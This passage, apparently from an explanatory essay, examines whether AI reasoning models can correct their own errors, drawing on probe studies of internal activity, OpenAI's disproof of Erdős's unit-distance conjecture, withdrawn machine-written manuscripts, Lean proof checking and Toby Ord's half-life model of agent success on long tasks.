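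All of these attempts had failed, so doubt could only help. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also asked models to recheck right answers, and the small Qwen model changed about a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones. More self-doubt will improve a model's results overall only if the model can tell when its doubts are justified.

### What the model's activity reveals

Models may contain information about whether their own answers are right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split traces from six open reasoning models wherever the model seemed to start afresh, at words such as "wait" or "alternatively". Most of the pieces contained a provisional answer. Another model labelled each answer as right or wrong, and the researchers trained a probe to predict the label from the reasoning model's internal activity at the end of the piece.

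A common score for such a probe is how often it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored 0.84 on competition mathematics for a Llama model distilled from R1, and above 0.9 on AIME problems for the largest distilled Qwen model. It could also partly predict, before the model had written an answer, whether that answer would be right. A probe for an ordinary Llama model of the same size did much worse, which suggests that training on long traces strengthens the signal.

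Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the distilled Llama model as soon as it had a provisional answer that was very likely right. Accuracy stayed at 88.6% while the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. With a slightly lower threshold for stopping, it wrote 24% fewer and accuracy was 88.2%. The model had therefore kept checking answers after its internal activity already indicated they were probably right. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that unexplained doubts in four other reasoning models were mostly misplaced.

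The test shows that models reason longer than they need to after reaching right answers, but not that they could correct wrong ones, because stopping early can only return an answer the model has already written. The probe was also trained using an answer key, and some of what it learned was specific to the subject. For the distilled Llama model, a probe trained on school mathematics scored only 0.56 on logic problems, little better than guessing, compared with 0.67 for one trained on logic. Zhang and colleagues also did not separate occasional mistakes from repeated ones, so a probe that identifies occasional mistakes well could still rate a confident, systematic error as right.

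### A famous conjecture that was false

The models in these studies are small by the standards of 2026. A striking case from a leading system is the unit-distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Erdős believed that the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart, among *n* points in a plane, could grow only slightly faster than *n*, as it does in a suitably scaled square grid. OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its reasoning models had disproved this. The model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

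The disproof bears on learned patterns because it required going against what most of the literature assumed. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Timothy Gowers writes that it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Thomas Bloom lists what a person would have needed to find the construction: time, a serious attempt to refute Erdős, faith in extending the grid to more complicated number systems, and enough knowledge of a distant branch of number theory to finish. Those number systems can have enormous degree, a measure of their complexity, and at one point the model's published reasoning includes the suggestion that this is "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

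In that remark, the model seems to question an assumption on suspicion alone, which led to a correct answer that experts had missed. This is the best example so far of what the argument for self-correction predicts. But it is unclear whether the model ever shared the experts' assumption. It may have looked for both a proof and a counterexample from the start, in which case it had no wrong pattern to overcome. Gowers points out that a computer could conceivably find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he does not say this happened here.

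The original reasoning might settle this, but OpenAI published only the rewritten summary, as Smithsonian magazine also notes, and that summary probably leaves out most of the dead ends. Gowers adds that much of the actual thinking might lie behind the steps in the chain of thought.

The finished proof is better documented. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. Bloom describes the original proof as completely valid, though it was more complicated than necessary because it controlled many prime numbers when one would have been enough. So the model either made no fatal error or repaired every one before it finished.

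### Errors the model left for others

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on unsolved mathematics problems. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks corrections in science, reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. Writing a minus for a plus is a typical slip and easy to correct in a line of algebra if someone notices it, but neither the model nor any check before publication caught this one.

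The figure of three in 722, about 0.4%, covers only errors found within a day, and a person quoted by Retraction Watch suspected there were more. It also excludes failures that never became manuscripts, so it is not the model's error rate. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts report solutions or progress on 372 of them. The record does not show how often the model abandoned or persisted with a wrong approach on the other problems.

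Proof checkers can catch such errors before publication. Lean, the best known of these programs, accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from earlier ones. The Xena Project reported in November 2026 that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. Lean rejects a proof if a sign error breaks the argument, but it can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the one in the manuscript.

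Some systems use a checker throughout their work, which makes it hard to judge self-correction from their final results. Quanta Magazine gives the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which relies on the proof checker Lean, and notes that ordinary software also guides and verifies the output of many AI agents. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in a long proof. It repairs 30 by itself, Lean rejects the steps containing the other 70, and the model uses the error messages to repair 60 of those. The system has repaired 90% of the errors, but the model's rate of self-correction is 30%, because Lean detected and located the rest.

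The unit-distance proof differs in this respect. When Quanta Magazine asked whether Lean had verified the model's work, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that people don't use Lean when they reason, and that the whole point was for the model to reason as they do. If so, the model itself found any errors it corrected on the way to the proof.

### Success on long tasks

If models could not correct themselves, they should fail more and more often as tasks get longer. In a 2025 essay, *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord examined this using data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR had measured how long each of its tasks, mostly in software, takes a skilled person. Ord found that a very simple model fitted the results quite well. An AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, so its chance of completing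 a task that takes a person *t* minutes is

success = 2^(−t/h)

Here *h* is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. To succeed 80% of the time, it would be limited to tasks of about 19 minutes. This is LeCun's compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. Ord suggested a similar cause, that a long task has many parts and failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

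An agent can correct some of its errors and still have a constant failure rate, because the rate counts only the errors it fails to repair. An agent that makes a potentially fatal error every 50 minutes and repairs none has the same success curve as one that makes such an error every 25 minutes and repairs half. When a new model has a longer half-life, the curve alone cannot show whether it makes fewer errors or repairs more of them. Ord noted that as tasks got longer, people's success rate fell more slowly than the formula predicts, and suggested that people might be better at recovering when part of a task goes wrong.

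Later results fit the formula less well. In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks of 4 hours and 49 minutes. With that half-life, it should have succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. The estimates are uncertain, since the range for the half-life ran from under two hours to over twenty. Taken at face value, they mean the model failed more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than the formula predicts.

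Better self-correction during long tasks could produce such a curve, because an agent that recovers from its early errors is less likely to fail because of later ones. Differences between tasks could also produce it. If some short tasks contain a step that the model gets wrong every time, while many long ones contain none, success will depend less on length than the formula implies. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to run each task many times and check whether the same tasks keep failing. They would also need to log every error during each run and record whether the model, a test or a person caught it.
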